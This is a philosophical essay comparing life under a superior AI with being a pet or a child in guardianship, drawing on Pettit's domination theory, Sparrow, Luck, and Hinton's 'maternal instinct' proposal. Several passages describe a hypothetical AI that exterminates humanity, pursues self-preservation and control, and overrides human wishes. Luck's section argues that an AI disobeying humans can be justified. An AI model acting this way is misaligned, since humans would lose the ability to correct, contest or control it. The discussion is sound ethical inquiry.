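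*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in 2025, has two endings. In the "race" ending, an AI with goals of its own kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. By 2035 datacentres and laboratories cover the Earth. There are also "bioengineered human-like creatures (to humans what corgis are to wolves)", which sit in office-like rooms all day, look at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything. Their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives, perhaps ones left over from training that rewarded it for looking good to human overseers.

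These creatures are not kept humans, who survive only as stored genomes and brain scans. The ending is therefore a poor guide to life as a pet, and the scenario is presented as one possible future among many. But it shows how an AI could value something about humans without valuing humans themselves. A breeder who likes flat faces still has to breed whole dogs, whereas an AI that likes approval and can engineer living things could make creatures that approve and leave out other human traits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be fatal, have a related worry that an AI that did preserve humans would edit them.

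### Dependence within one lifetime

Without genetic engineering, changing humans in this way would be very slow. With 25-year generations, the six generations it took to produce the first elite foxes would take 150 years in humans, and the twenty it took for elite foxes to make up a third of the pups would take 500. A keeper that selected as strictly as Belyaev would also have to prevent about 95% of men and 80% of women from having children, which is hard to reconcile with wishing them well.

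Learned dependence develops much faster than inherited tameness. To tell the two apart, the fox team transplanted embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, using coat colour to identify the pups. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. Trut remembers an aggressive vixen that growled at her tame foster pups for running to greet people, grabbed them by the neck and threw them back in the nest. Upbringing still mattered. When a tame fox called Pushinka moved into a small house with Trut in 1974, she raced around in distress and at first would not eat. After about a week of living together, she settled down and lay at Trut's feet.

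When people forget how to cook or find their way home because a machine does it for them, the change is learned, and their children are born with the same abilities as anyone else's. Jones is concerned with this kind of change, and says that domestication "arrives with comfort, care, and convenience" rather than threats. Jones's lecture sorts possible lives with AI by animal. In a dog's life, the system orders the groceries and spots illness before symptoms appear, while people gradually stop providing for themselves. In a cat's life, AI helps but does not supervise, and people can refuse it or walk away. Reptiles have choices, but only inside an enclosure that someone else designed. Birds are safe in cages too small for what they can do, and fish stay healthy as long as nothing goes wrong with the tank.

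The cat's life is the most attractive of the five for anyone who values autonomy, but it requires somewhere outside to go. Jones's remedy is "human re-wilding", meaning technology that leaves people to make their own choices, even inefficient ones. In one project, Jones's team at Swansea collected data from older people's homes and gave it back to them as heatmaps, physical objects and AI-generated stories, so that they could make sense of their own lives. Much the same sensors can make people less dependent if the information goes to them, or more dependent if it goes to whoever is watching over them.

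The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that domestication of this kind is likelier than extinction. One reason is that an AI that killed everybody would have nobody left to pay for its servers or repair its cables. That would protect people only until robots could do the repairs, as they can in *AI 2027* before the killing starts. The essay's better reason is that AI could become as hard to give up as the motorways that cut through people's neighbourhoods, which are difficult to remove because so many others now rely on them. This could happen whatever the AI's motives were, or if it had none.

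Learned dependence is reversible in principle, but only if someone remembers the skills and wants to teach them. After several generations of comfort, there might be no one left who does, and the children's ability to learn would then make little practical difference.

### Content by design

In the 1990s Trut's team sold some of its tame foxes to Scandinavian fur breeders. According to Trut, animal-rights groups had been pressing the breeders to develop animals that did not suffer stress in captivity. A breeder can reduce a fox's stress by improving the cage or by changing the fox, and changing the fox is probably cheaper in the long run. If that works, and the new foxes are perfectly content in the old cages until someone kills them for their fur, have they had a good life?

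One view is that breeding an animal to be content with its keeper at least gives it a better life, because the contentment is real. A tame fox has lower levels of stress hormones than a wild one and more serotonin, a brain chemical that helps to restrain aggression, so it isn't just hiding its misery. It isn't obvious why a breeder's role should matter, since nobody chooses their own temperament. Humans didn't choose their evolved taste for sugar and company either, and we don't usually discount the happiness of naturally cheerful people. On this view, wolves weren't ruined by being bred into corgis, and the approving creatures in *AI 2027* may be enjoying their lives.

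Contentment is normally evidence of how well an animal is living, but a keeper who breeds for contentment destroys that evidence. If an ordinary dog is content, it is probably warm, fed and free of pain, because its mood depends on those things. A creature bred to be content with everything would be content with a bad life too. Breeding can also stop an animal from complaining without removing its needs. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes an experiment in which researchers bred red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans. The birds became calmer, but they wanted to perch and bathe in dust as much as before. In a bare cage, such a bird might look fine to a keeper who checked only whether it was calm.

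The junglefowl show that the breeding was incomplete, but a sufficiently thorough keeper could remove the wish to perch as well. The two answers would then really conflict. Someone who thinks a good life consists of feeling content would find nothing wrong, while someone who thinks it also includes health, or running one's own life, would say that the keeper had taken away the bird's interest in something it still lacks.

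There is a stronger objection to Butler's argument that this contentment is a reason to accept domestication. The people who would be better off are descendants whom the keeper would have altered to like whatever it had arranged, rather than the people deciding now. A keeper could defend any alteration in this way, as long as it also made the humans pleased with it. Their happiness would still matter once they existed, and it would be cruel to take it from them. But if they would have been just as grateful for a worse life, their gratitude is no reason to choose this one for them.

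## Is a contented pet missing anything?

Suppose a dog is healthy and has a temperament that suits its life, and its owner has money, a secure home and no thought of ever giving the dog up. Sparrow argues that a human in the dog's position would still lack freedom, and that no amount of kindness from the owner could supply it.

The argument depends on an old idea of freedom that the political philosopher Philip Pettit has revived. A Roman slave with a gentle master might do as he pleased all day and still be a slave. For the Romans, as Pettit told the magazine Persuasion, being free meant having no "boss". On a more familiar modern view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, which would make this slave as free as anyone else while his master left him alone. Philosophers who hold the Roman view are known as republicans, after the Roman Republic.

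### Power that nobody uses

Republicans call the slave's problem domination. In Pettit's definition of 1997, which Sparrow adopts, one party dominates another to the extent that it

1. is able to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in choices that the other party could make.

Interference includes much more than force. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Dog owners remove options by shutting doors, replace them by spraying the sofa with something bitter, and misrepresent them by hiding a pill in cheese.

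Power is arbitrary in this sense if its holder can use it on their own judgement and nothing forces them to follow what the weaker party wants. Even an owner who thinks carefully about what the dog would prefer has arbitrary power over it. As for the choices in the third condition, Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the "basic liberties", the choices people need for a good life in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage their own affairs.

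None of the conditions requires the powerful party to do anything. Pettit imagines an employee whose boss could fire them for airing political opinions but lets them speak as they wish at election time. In Pettit's terms, the employee has latitude but not liberty, because their freedom to speak still depends on the boss's will. One reason to count unused power as domination is that people often work hard to keep it unused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) mentions women who escape a man's interference by flattering or avoiding him. If domination required actual interference, these women would not count as dominated.

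Critics object that many people have the power to interfere with others. The encyclopedia describes "gentle giants", who could overpower anyone they meet but never would, and carers who could throw a patient down the stairs. If all of them dominate the people around them, domination is too common to be worth complaining about. One reply is to count only what people could do without risking a penalty. A nurse who threw a patient downstairs would probably go to prison, so the nurse cannot do it at will. This reply seems right, and it means that most nurses and gentle giants don't dominate anyone. Dog owners still dominate their dogs to some extent, because they can be punished for beating a dog but not for having a healthy one put down. A superior AI would still count as dominating people, because nobody could penalise it.

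Pettit also offers two tests of whether a relationship involves domination. One is contestability, meaning whether the people affected by a decision can effectively challenge it when it does not suit their interests or ideas. Citizens can do this through courts, elections and protests. Sparrow stresses that a challenge must be able to stop the powerful as well as inform them, and that citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it. A dog can contest a bath by hiding under the bed, but it avoids the bath only if the owner chooses not to move the bed.

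Pettit's eyeball test asks whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test is about reasons rather than feelings, so a dog doesn't pass just because it gazes at its owner for much of the day. Pettit points out that a brave person may feel no fear of a master, and that a timid one may be afraid of somebody with no power over them. Someone who learns only afterwards that they were in another person's power was still not fully free at the time. On this account, a pet's contentment is not evidence either way about whether its owner dominates it.

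### Sparrow's case against the kind keeper

Sparrow argues that a superior AI could interfere in any human choice, and humans could not stop it. Only its own judgement would limit what it did, so it would dominate us, and we would be unfree however well it behaved. Sparrow expects people to feel this, too. They would have reason to pander to the AI, much as cats and dogs work to please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to plan while worrying about how it might respond.

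Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only for our good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. Alternatively, the AI could ask people what they want and carry it out, like a civil service working for an elected parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can clearly help people reach their own goals. But if the AI could ignore their wishes whenever it disagreed, it would be obeying them only because it chose to.

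The reply has a stronger version, in which the AI is so friendly that it will never want to harm us. Sparrow says this takes republican intuitions to their limits, but still rejects it because the AI could "eat" us if it wanted to. To leave humans free, an AI would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could not want to. Sparrow doubts that such a machine would be a genuine agent, or that people could impose such limits on a superintelligence. If the AI's motives could never change, any mistake in its idea of our interests would also be permanent.

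Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that a complaints procedure might not help even if the AI agreed to abide by it. To contest a decision, people must be able to tell when it is arbitrary, and Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority against six requirements, including accountability and the possibility of shutting it down, and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might repair two of the failures, but Rost thinks the problem of domination needs new theory. The safeguards also tend to fail together, because each relies on people being able to see what the authority is doing.

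People sometimes contest experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. For example, a patient who doubts a surgeon can ask another surgeon. This works because the second surgeon is as competent as the first and does not answer to them. Humans kept by a single AI would have nobody like that to ask.

### Should we hope there is no God?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) accepts nearly all of Sparrow's reasoning about power but denies that the conclusion is so bad. Luck uses a plane journey to explain what is at stake. Most of us board planes although they sometimes crash, because we will probably arrive safely. If the best we could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after several traumatic days, we would refuse to board whatever the odds. Likewise, if the best possible outcome of building a superior AI is bad, we need not work out how likely the other outcomes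 are.

Luck sets out the argument in numbered steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should not want a benign superior AI.
4. So we should not want a benign superior AI.

The third step needs separate support. Wanting not to be dominated means wanting nothing around that could interfere arbitrarily in our choices, and even a benign superior AI could do so.

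Luck then replaces the AI with God. This God need only be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI, and may never have intervened in the world. All of Sparrow's objections to the AI still apply. God's goodness would not give us control over God's decisions, we could not remove God from power, and we could hardly look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts the argument about AI should also hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to find this unacceptable, including some who do not believe in God but would like to.

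Some philosophers do accept it. Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there is no God. Kahane argues in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?* that it is coherent to think God's existence would make the world, or our lives, worse overall. Luck's comparison will not trouble anyone who already holds that view.

It may not trouble many believers either, because they could be glad of a benevolent God and still not want to build an AI with similar power over them. If God exists, humans have always been in God's power and have given up nothing. A superior AI would be built by people and would take away independence they now have.

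### Interfering for the right reasons

Luck's own solution is to reject the first step, using two imagined futures as support. In both, humanity builds a benign AI and uses it to develop technologies that make people decadent and fearful. These people then decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comforts. In the first future, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops humans from doing this.

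The AI in the second future dominates humanity, yet Luck thinks it is plainly the better AI. So perhaps we should want to be "optimally free" rather than as free as possible, that is, to have as much freedom as is compatible with being under a power that would intervene only when intervening was right. Luck compares this to Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some dominating power over their children.

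The story shows that freedom can matter less than preventing an atrocity. Sparrow more or less grants this, saying that in some circumstances we might be right to agree to become an AI's pet, though we should see this as a threat rather than a promise. So Luck and Sparrow disagree partly about how much freedom is worth. Luck's example makes it easy to decide against freedom, because the victims are outsiders and the crime is genocide.

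Very little of what a pet's keeper does is like that. A dog owner mostly interferes for the dog's own sake, by taking away chocolate or stopping a fight. An AI with the same attitude might forbid people mountaineering, cigarettes or an obviously doomed marriage, and it is much less clear that their own good would be the right reason to do so. Luck recognises that there are borderline cases, and holds that an intervention must be worth the freedom it takes away. For example, it would be wrong to stop a parent scolding a child slightly too harshly, and right to stop one burning a child with a cigarette. Luck expects a superior AI to see more clearly than we do where the border lies. It surely would on questions of fact, but the border also depends on how much weight freedom deserves, and people who agree about all the facts still disagree about that.

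In Luck's example, the AI could not save the aliens without dominating humanity, even if humanity had instructed it in advance to stop any future attack. A republican might think such an instruction would avoid domination because the AI would be carrying out a human decision, just as Odysseus's crew followed his earlier orders when they tied him to the mast and ignored his later ones until the ship was past the Sirens. But the decadent humans in Luck's story would cancel the instruction at once. The AI would then have to let the aliens die or dominate the humans by refusing to obey. The example therefore still shows that it would sometimes be better for a good power to dominate us.

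Luck claims only that losing freedom to the right kind of dominator need not be bad, and is not especially confident that a benign superior AI would be that kind. The argument therefore does not yet give a reason to build such an AI.

### A keeper that cannot want to harm us

Sparrow and Luck both leave it unclear whether an AI that was unable to want to harm us would dominate us. Sparrow allows that such an AI might leave us free, but also says that an AI dominates us if it could eat us should it want to. A machine that can never want to eat us still meets that condition, just as a devoted grandmother could drown the baby if she wanted to.

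Sparrow's doubt that such a machine would be an agent is easier to answer. Most people, as Luck points out, are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Mawson argues similarly in *Freedom, human and divine* that being unable to be less than perfectly good does not make God less free or powerful.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds that inner restraints reduce domination only if they disable a person as a deep-seated neurosis does. A man who faints at the sight of blood cannot stab anyone at will, whereas a man who is merely too decent to do so could still change his mind. An AI whose design ruled out harmful wishes seems closer to the man who faints. In a recent paper, Pettit writes that an agent who does not know that it has the means to interfere has "a material power of interfering but not a power of interference, period".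 If ignorance can take away the power while leaving the means, an inability to want to use the means might too, although Pettit does not say this.

Liberal critics of Pettit, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, would reach the same result more quickly. In their view, unused power reduces a person's freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely. Suppose a benign AI had one chance in a million of turning on humanity this century, while a democratic government had one chance in ten of becoming a tyranny. A liberal could reasonably feel freer under the AI. Pettit accepts that the odds matter, but thinks that being in someone's power is a separate ground for complaint, however small the odds. His view is persuasive when the master is kind, because temperaments change. It is much less persuasive if the chance of interference really is zero, because it is then hard to say what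 the weaker party is exposed to.

An AI that cannot want to harm us does not dominate us, at least in that respect, but it may still want to overrule us. An owner who could never bear to hurt a dog will still have it neutered. Pettit, whom Luck quotes, calls such paternalism "an exemplar of domination", because it follows the stronger party's view of the weaker party's interests. To leave humans fully free, an AI would have to be unable even to want to overrule them. It would then be their servant rather than their keeper, and would not stop them from attacking the aliens.

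People would also need to know whether their AI was incapable of wanting to harm them or had just not wanted to so far. Luck can stipulate that God is perfectly good, but people would have to check whether the AI is safe. Both kinds of AI would look the same from the outside, so people who could not verify the design would have the same reason to be careful around either.

### Does the dog lose anything?

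Sparrow writes that to be a pet is to be enslaved, and Pettit has used the similar image of a horse that is not free even though its rider lets it wander wherever it likes. Both are talking about human liberty. Sparrow's remark would be odd as a claim about dogs, which do not seem to mind being pets, and in the 2026 paper Pettit accepts that domination matters only when its victims are natural persons, or human beings. If a dog loses nothing by being in its owner's power, a human could envy how well the dog is fed and still have good reason to refuse its position.

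In *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012), the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues that a contented dog is missing nothing. He holds that animals have rights because they have interests, including interests in not suffering and in staying alive, but that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake. On his view, confinement is bad for a hen only if it hurts or frustrates her or prevents her from doing something she enjoys. Cochrane therefore thinks it can be acceptable to keep pets, and even to own them, as long as they live well.

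Humans differ from most other animals, in Cochrane's view, because they can form an idea of how they want to live, judge whether it is good, change it and pursue it. A dog acts on its desires but, as far as anyone knows, never wonders whether it ought to want something else. Someone who decides how another person will live takes over this choosing and revising, and so wrongs that person even if the life is pleasant. Cochrane allows that a few other species, such as great apes, may also be able to choose and revise how they want to live.

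In the seventeenth century, John Locke described a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a room with somebody he has longed to talk to, and is locked in. He wakes up delighted and has no wish to leave. Locke used the story to show that a person can stay somewhere willingly without being free to go. If the man never tries the door, he enjoys his evening just as much as he would have with the door open, but most people would still think that whoever locked it had wronged him. It is hard to think the same of an owner who locks the door while a dog sleeps contentedly inside.

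There is evidence against drawing the line so sharply. Monkeys that gained nothing by choosing the order of their tasks still preferred to choose. Cochrane could reply that control is good for monkeys because of how it makes them feel, and so is part of their welfare. We can test this reply by asking whether fake control would be just as good. Imagine a marmoset with a switch connected to nothing, and a keeper who turns on the lamp whenever the marmoset presses it. The marmoset seems to have everything a working switch would give it. Now imagine a town whose council debates and votes every month, while an AI predicts each vote and makes its own arrangements to match. The councillors would be appalled to find out, even if every vote had gone as they wished, because they cared about running the town and had not been running it.

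In *Why Animals Have an Interest in Freedom* (2015), Andreas Schmidt accepts for the sake of argument that freedom matters to animals only as a means to their other interests. He argues that keepers should still care about freedom in general, because they rarely know in advance which particular freedoms an animal will need. For example, polar bears at one zoo benefited from dens that they hardly used. But the argument is strongest when the keeper is ignorant. A keeper that understood its animals almost perfectly could supply what they needed and withhold other freedoms. A dog kept by a superior AI would live much like this, and might do very well. If Cochrane is right about humans, the missing freedoms would still be a loss to them.

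Captivity also harms humans more than pets in ways that do not depend on any theory of liberty. A dog taken to be killed in September 1939 had not dreaded it in the weeks before, but humans would know what their keeper could do. They would also remember, or read, that humans had once run their own affairs. They make plans that take decades, and such plans are worth much less if somebody else can cancel them. Humans also care, as dogs do not, about being consulted and taken seriously. Pettit has described the standing of a free person as being "a voice worth hearing and an ear worth addressing".

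Understanding can make captivity easier as well as harder. A person who had good reason to trust the AI might be calmer than a nervous dog, and many religious people take comfort in thinking that their lives are in God's hands. Plenty of people with little control over their circumstances also live well. So some humans could probably flourish as pets, and for most people life as a pet would be better than death.

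On Cochrane's view, the interest in liberty depends on the ability to reflect on how to live. If a keeper bred humans to suit captivity and their descendants lacked that ability, those descendants would lose no more by captivity than a spaniel does. Cochrane's account could explain why it is wrong to lock up people as they are now, but it would need a further principle to explain why it is wrong to replace them with such descendants.

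### Ending pet keeping, or making pets citizens

Philosophers who think even well-kept pets are in an unjust position disagree about the remedy. Gary Francione, a legal scholar at Rutgers University, wants pet keeping to end. In *The Case Against Pets* (2016), he and Anna Charlton argue that domesticated animals depend on humans for everything that matters to them and, unlike children, will never outgrow it, because people bred them to be dependent. Francione and Charlton also object to animals' legal status as property, but better laws would not satisfy them. They would not let the last two dogs in the world breed, even if every dog were certain of a loving home.

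Francione and Charlton lived with six rescued dogs when they wrote this. They think people must look after the domesticated animals that already exist and stop producing more.

An AI that applied this reasoning to humans might care tenderly for everyone now alive and prevent any more births. But the argument applies to creatures whose dependence people have bred into them, and humans are not like that, or not yet. Francione's principles suggest that a keeper should leave alone a population that could manage by itself. The danger is that several generations of comfort could leave humans unable to cope by themselves, and the argument for letting them die out would then apply.

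Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka share Francione's view that people have wronged domesticated animals, but they reject his proposal to phase those animals out. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they point out that a country that frees its slaves owes them equal membership in society, and that nobody would think of phasing them out. They also argue that dependence isn't degrading in itself, since every human is dependent at some point, and that what matters is how others respond to it. They propose three kinds of political status for animals, based on how each group lives in relation to people. The last column of the table extends the scheme to humans living under a superior AI.

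| Status | Animals | What it gives them | Rough equivalent for humans under AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Domesticated animals, such as dogs and sheep | A home in the community, care, and interests that count when it makes its rules | Full membership of a society that the AI runs |
| Residency, or "denizenship" | Wild animals living among people, such as pigeons and urban foxes | A secure right to stay, with fewer benefits and fewer duties | Living in the gaps of an AI's world, safe but without a say |
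| Sovereignty | Animals living in the wild | Territory of their own, which outsiders may not take over or manage | Running human affairs on human land |

Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that a dog can be a citizen even though it can't vote. Some human citizens cannot vote or explain themselves either, and they take part with the help of people who know them well. A dog likewise shows by its behaviour which company, games and routes it likes, and someone who knows the dog can interpret this and act on it. Citizenship would also bring duties, such as learning not to bite. It would rule out keeping animals for slaughter, but it might permit a dog to guard sheep if it enjoyed the work.

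Citizenship would be much better for a dog than being property, but a great deal would still depend on whoever interprets the dog's preferences, who might easily find that the dog prefers whatever is most convenient. In a human society, a neighbour can report the owner, and a court can take the dog away. A superior AI that granted citizenship to humans would fill all three roles of interpreter, neighbour and court. Humans, unlike dogs, could speak for themselves, but the AI would still decide whether to listen.

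Cochrane makes a different criticism of the scheme in *Cosmozoopolis* (2013), arguing that an animal's basic rights should not depend on which group it belongs to. A pigeon feels pain as a dog does, so it is unclear why the dog should get veterinary care when the pigeon is only allowed to stay. The same worry would arise if an AI gave more care to the people who lived closest to it.

Of the three, sovereignty would probably appeal most to people who agree with Sparrow, because it leaves humans to make their own decisions, including bad ones. It also deals fairly well with Luck's aliens. Sovereign nations have no right to invade their neighbours, so an AI could stop humans from attacking another civilisation without running their lives at home, much as countries may resist an invader without governing it. Donaldson and Kymlicka also allow outsiders to help a sovereign community in a disaster,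 as long as the help does not undermine its ability to run itself. But wild animals would keep their territory only because humans had agreed to respect the boundary, and an AI that drew a similar boundary around human affairs could also move it.

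## Why does guardianship of a child end, and could humans outgrow an AI guardian?

Nearly everyone has lived under a guardian who could overrule them, and most people have since left that guardianship. Parents decide where small children live, what they eat and whether they have operations. By Pettit's definition, parents dominate small children about as thoroughly as an owner dominates a dog. Few people object, partly because children grow up. If an AI became humanity's guardian, it would matter a great deal whether its power ended in the same way.

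### What gives parents the right

Locke had to explain parental power because royalists were using it to defend absolute monarchy. Sir Robert Filmer had argued that kings rule their people by the same natural right that fathers have over their children, which would make every subject a minor for life. Locke replied in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that Filmer had misunderstood the power of fathers.

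In Locke's account, parents have a duty to look after a child who cannot yet reason well enough to manage alone, and they have the power over the child that this duty requires. They do not get this power by begetting the child, so a father who abandons his child loses it, and a foster-father who takes on the duty gains it. Locke compared the child's subjection to swaddling clothes, which age and reason loosen until they "drop quite off". Grown-up children still owe their parents honour but no longer have to obey them.

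Locke also held children to the same standard as their parents. Under English law, a man became free when he could understand the law, which the law presumed to happen at 21. If this had made the father free, it would make the son free too, even if the son was less clever than his father.

On Locke's view, an AI would not need to have given birth to us to be our guardian. But adults can already understand the law, so they would already have outgrown guardianship. An AI might answer that Locke was writing about equality among "creatures of the same species and rank", and that it was of a higher rank. Locke did think people could use lower animals for their own purposes, so this answer would justify owning humans as easily as looking after them. That makes it a poor argument for guardianship in particular.

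In a 1980 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg asked what guardians must avoid doing before a child grows up. He pointed out that some of a child's rights are adult rights that its guardians hold in trust until the child can use them. A baby cannot walk down the street, for example, but someone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to do so. Feinberg called these rights, taken together, the right to an open future. He used the idea to discuss Amish parents who had won permission from the US Supreme Court to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which left the children well prepared for farming but poorly prepared for most other jobs.

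No upbringing keeps every future open. Time spent practising the violin can't be spent on football, and a child who dabbled in everything to preserve its options might never become good at anything. Feinberg's right to an open future makes more sense as a ban on closing off large parts of ordinary adult life, above all the ability to decide things for oneself. This would still be a demanding rule for an AI guardian. The guardian would break it if people enjoyed its help so much that they forgot how to run a hospital or a power grid, because they would have lost the ability to take back control. But the rule protects only wards who are going to grow up, so a guardian who expected humans never to run their own affairs would have nothing to hold in trust for them.

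Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), guardianship loosens gradually. Parents are expected to guide children in line with their "evolving capacities", and children's views carry more weight as they mature. Childhood ends at 18, unless national law sets an earlier age. English judges had already been moving the same way. In 1969 Lord Denning called a parent's right to custody a "dwindling right", which starts as control and ends as little more than advice. In 1985 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a girl under 16 could get contraceptive treatment without her parents' consent if she understood well enough what it involved. Her parents' power could therefore end for that decision but continue for others she might not be ready to make, such as taking out a mortgage.

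The philosopher Anca Gheaus asks how much domination children should have to accept before guardianship ends. In a 2021 passage that Luck quotes, Gheaus argues that nobody could remove parents' power to act against a child's interests with impunity without sacrificing the child's more important interest in adequate care and intimacy. Constant inspection of homes, for example, would prevent some cruelty but disrupt the intimacy of many families. So adults should look for the "least dominating child-rearing arrangement" they can manage, and accept the domination that remains.

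This defence of parents is hard to extend to an AI. Parents need some unsupervised power because people cannot easily be close to a child while an official watches. An AI could presumably be just as warm under inspection, though humans might not be able to inspect it. The other half of Gheaus's view would still require the AI to give up each power once humans could manage without it.

### Competent enough, or as competent as the guardian?

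These accounts agree that power over a child should end when the child becomes competent, but competence can be judged by a fixed or a relative standard. If the standard is being able to manage an ordinary life, human adults already meet it, so an AI has no claim to guard them. If a person instead needs a guardian whenever someone far more competent is available, adults would become wards again once a superior AI arrived.

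An invented example shows how much the readings differ. Suppose we could measure competence on a single scale, on which a five-year-old scores 10, an 18-year-old 55 and an older adult 60, and a person needs 50 to run their own life. Under the fixed rule, guardianship ends for anyone who scores at least 50. Under the relative rule, it ends for anyone who scores at least half as much as the guardian. The AI scores 600 when it arrives. The last two rows of the table assume that drugs, implants or genetic engineering have doubled adults' scores every ten years.

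| Ward and guardian (all figures invented) | Ward's score | Guardian's score | Fixed rule | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old and parent | 10 | 60 | Ward | Ward |
| 18-year-old and parent | 55 | 60 | Free | Free |
| Adult and newly arrived AI | 60 | 600 | Free | Ward |
| 30 years later: AI has not improved, adult not enhanced | 60 | 600 | Free | Ward |
| 30 years later: AI has not improved, adult enhanced | 480 | 600 | Free | Free |
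| 30 years later: AI has improved as fast as the enhanced adult | 480 | 4,800 | Free | Ward |

In ordinary families the two rules mostly give the same result, which is probably why hardly anyone has had to choose between them. With an AI they give completely different ones. Under the relative rule, humans would have to gain on the AI. Unenhanced humans would stay at 60 for ever, so they would remain under guardianship even if the AI stopped improving. Enhanced humans would reach half the AI's score after about 23 years if that score stayed fixed, or about 46 years if it doubled every 20 years. In either case, their guardian would have to allow the enhancement.

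Among humans, the relative rule would also let a genius who scored 130 on the same invented scale take charge of an ordinary adult. The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised this problem in a 1979 essay about adults with mild intellectual disabilities. He asked why, if a difference in intelligence entitles most people to restrict these adults, it doesn't also entitle the gifted to restrict most people. His answer was that many tasks in adult life take a certain amount of ability, and that having more makes little difference. For example, anyone who can understand a lease is entitled to sign one, and a professor of property law who understands it better is no more entitled to do so.

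Wikler also noted that societies decide how difficult these tasks are, and usually set them at a level the average person can manage. A superior AI could raise that level by filling the world with contracts, machines and hazards that only another AI could understand. The pass mark might then rise from 50 to 500, and adults would fail without becoming any less able. The fixed rule therefore protects people only if the guardian cannot raise the pass mark.

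A rule that ends guardianship at a fixed age doesn't require adults to be wise. They may smoke, marry badly and lose their savings without getting a guardian, and when they endanger others, the police can stop them without taking over the rest of their lives. This is one reply to the argument that humans are still unfit to govern themselves at 50 because we have fought two world wars and are overheating the planet. Luck mentions, without endorsing it, the argument that humans, like children, are too immature to govern themselves.

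The fixed reading better explains why children have guardians, and it would give a superior AI only the right to advise us and perhaps to stop us harming others. But the AI might not accept that reading. The law ends guardianship at a set age rather than letting parents decide when their children are ready, because some parents would never decide that they were. Age is a crude test, since plenty of 17-year-olds are more sensible than plenty of 30-year-olds, but parents cannot postpone it. Humanity has no equivalent age of majority, so an AI guardian would decide both what counts as readiness and whether we had reached it.

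### Hinton's AI mothers

The best-known proposal for an AI guardian comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton argued that any smart AI will quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton concluded people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it "maternal instincts".

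Hinton looked for cases in which a less intelligent creature controls a more intelligent one, and found only a baby and its mother. He complains that the leaders of technology companies picture superintelligence as an assistant who takes orders. He prefers the model of a mother because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). This is an odd reason to prefer a mother, but a candid one, because people could not fire a superior AI whatever they called it.

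According to Boran, Hinton also used a child to illustrate the danger, saying that a superintelligent AI could manage people as an adult manages a three-year-old, by offering the digital equivalent of sweets. The gap in ability is much the same in both comparisons, and only the adult's motives differ.

Hinton has since used pets as an example too. In an interview reproduced in Chinese in 听雨's *Hinton吹哨了* ("Hinton blows the whistle", 2026), he says that cats and dogs influence people in much the same way as babies do. His children had a cat called Tia, who stared at people with big eyes when she wanted cheese, and nobody could resist forever. The interviewer suggested that perhaps humans are in the cat's position. On this account, being an AI's child and being its pet are more alike than they sound, because in both cases the weaker party depends on the stronger one finding it hard to refuse.

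### How a baby gets its way

A baby influences its mother without a plan, largely because her own brain prompts her to respond. TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025) reports a December 2025 conversation in which Hinton describes a mother who "can't bear the sound of the baby crying". Comforting the baby stops the noise, so she learns to do it quickly. Hormones also affect how she responds, and being nice to the baby is rewarding in itself. An article on illuminem describes reward circuits that switch from aversion to attraction when an infant is present. Female rats that have never been pregnant usually avoid pups, but hormones released towards the end of pregnancy make females seek them out.

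Maternal care evolved in mammals because their young die without it, and the young carry half their mother's genes. Mothers who ignored their crying young left fewer descendants. Mothers also evolved to stop feeding their young after a time. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out that a mother and her young can be expected to disagree about when care should end. After a certain point, she passes on more of her genes by weaning this baby and putting her effort into the next one, while the baby would still gain from a little more milk.

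Hinton's word "control" is too strong for what a baby does. A baby can get fed or cuddled by crying, but it cannot choose where the family lives or avoid a vaccination by screaming. In Pettit's terms, its mother still has arbitrary power over it, because crying affects only the decisions she lets it affect. A dog's whining at the back door is limited in the same way.

### Could anyone build a mother?

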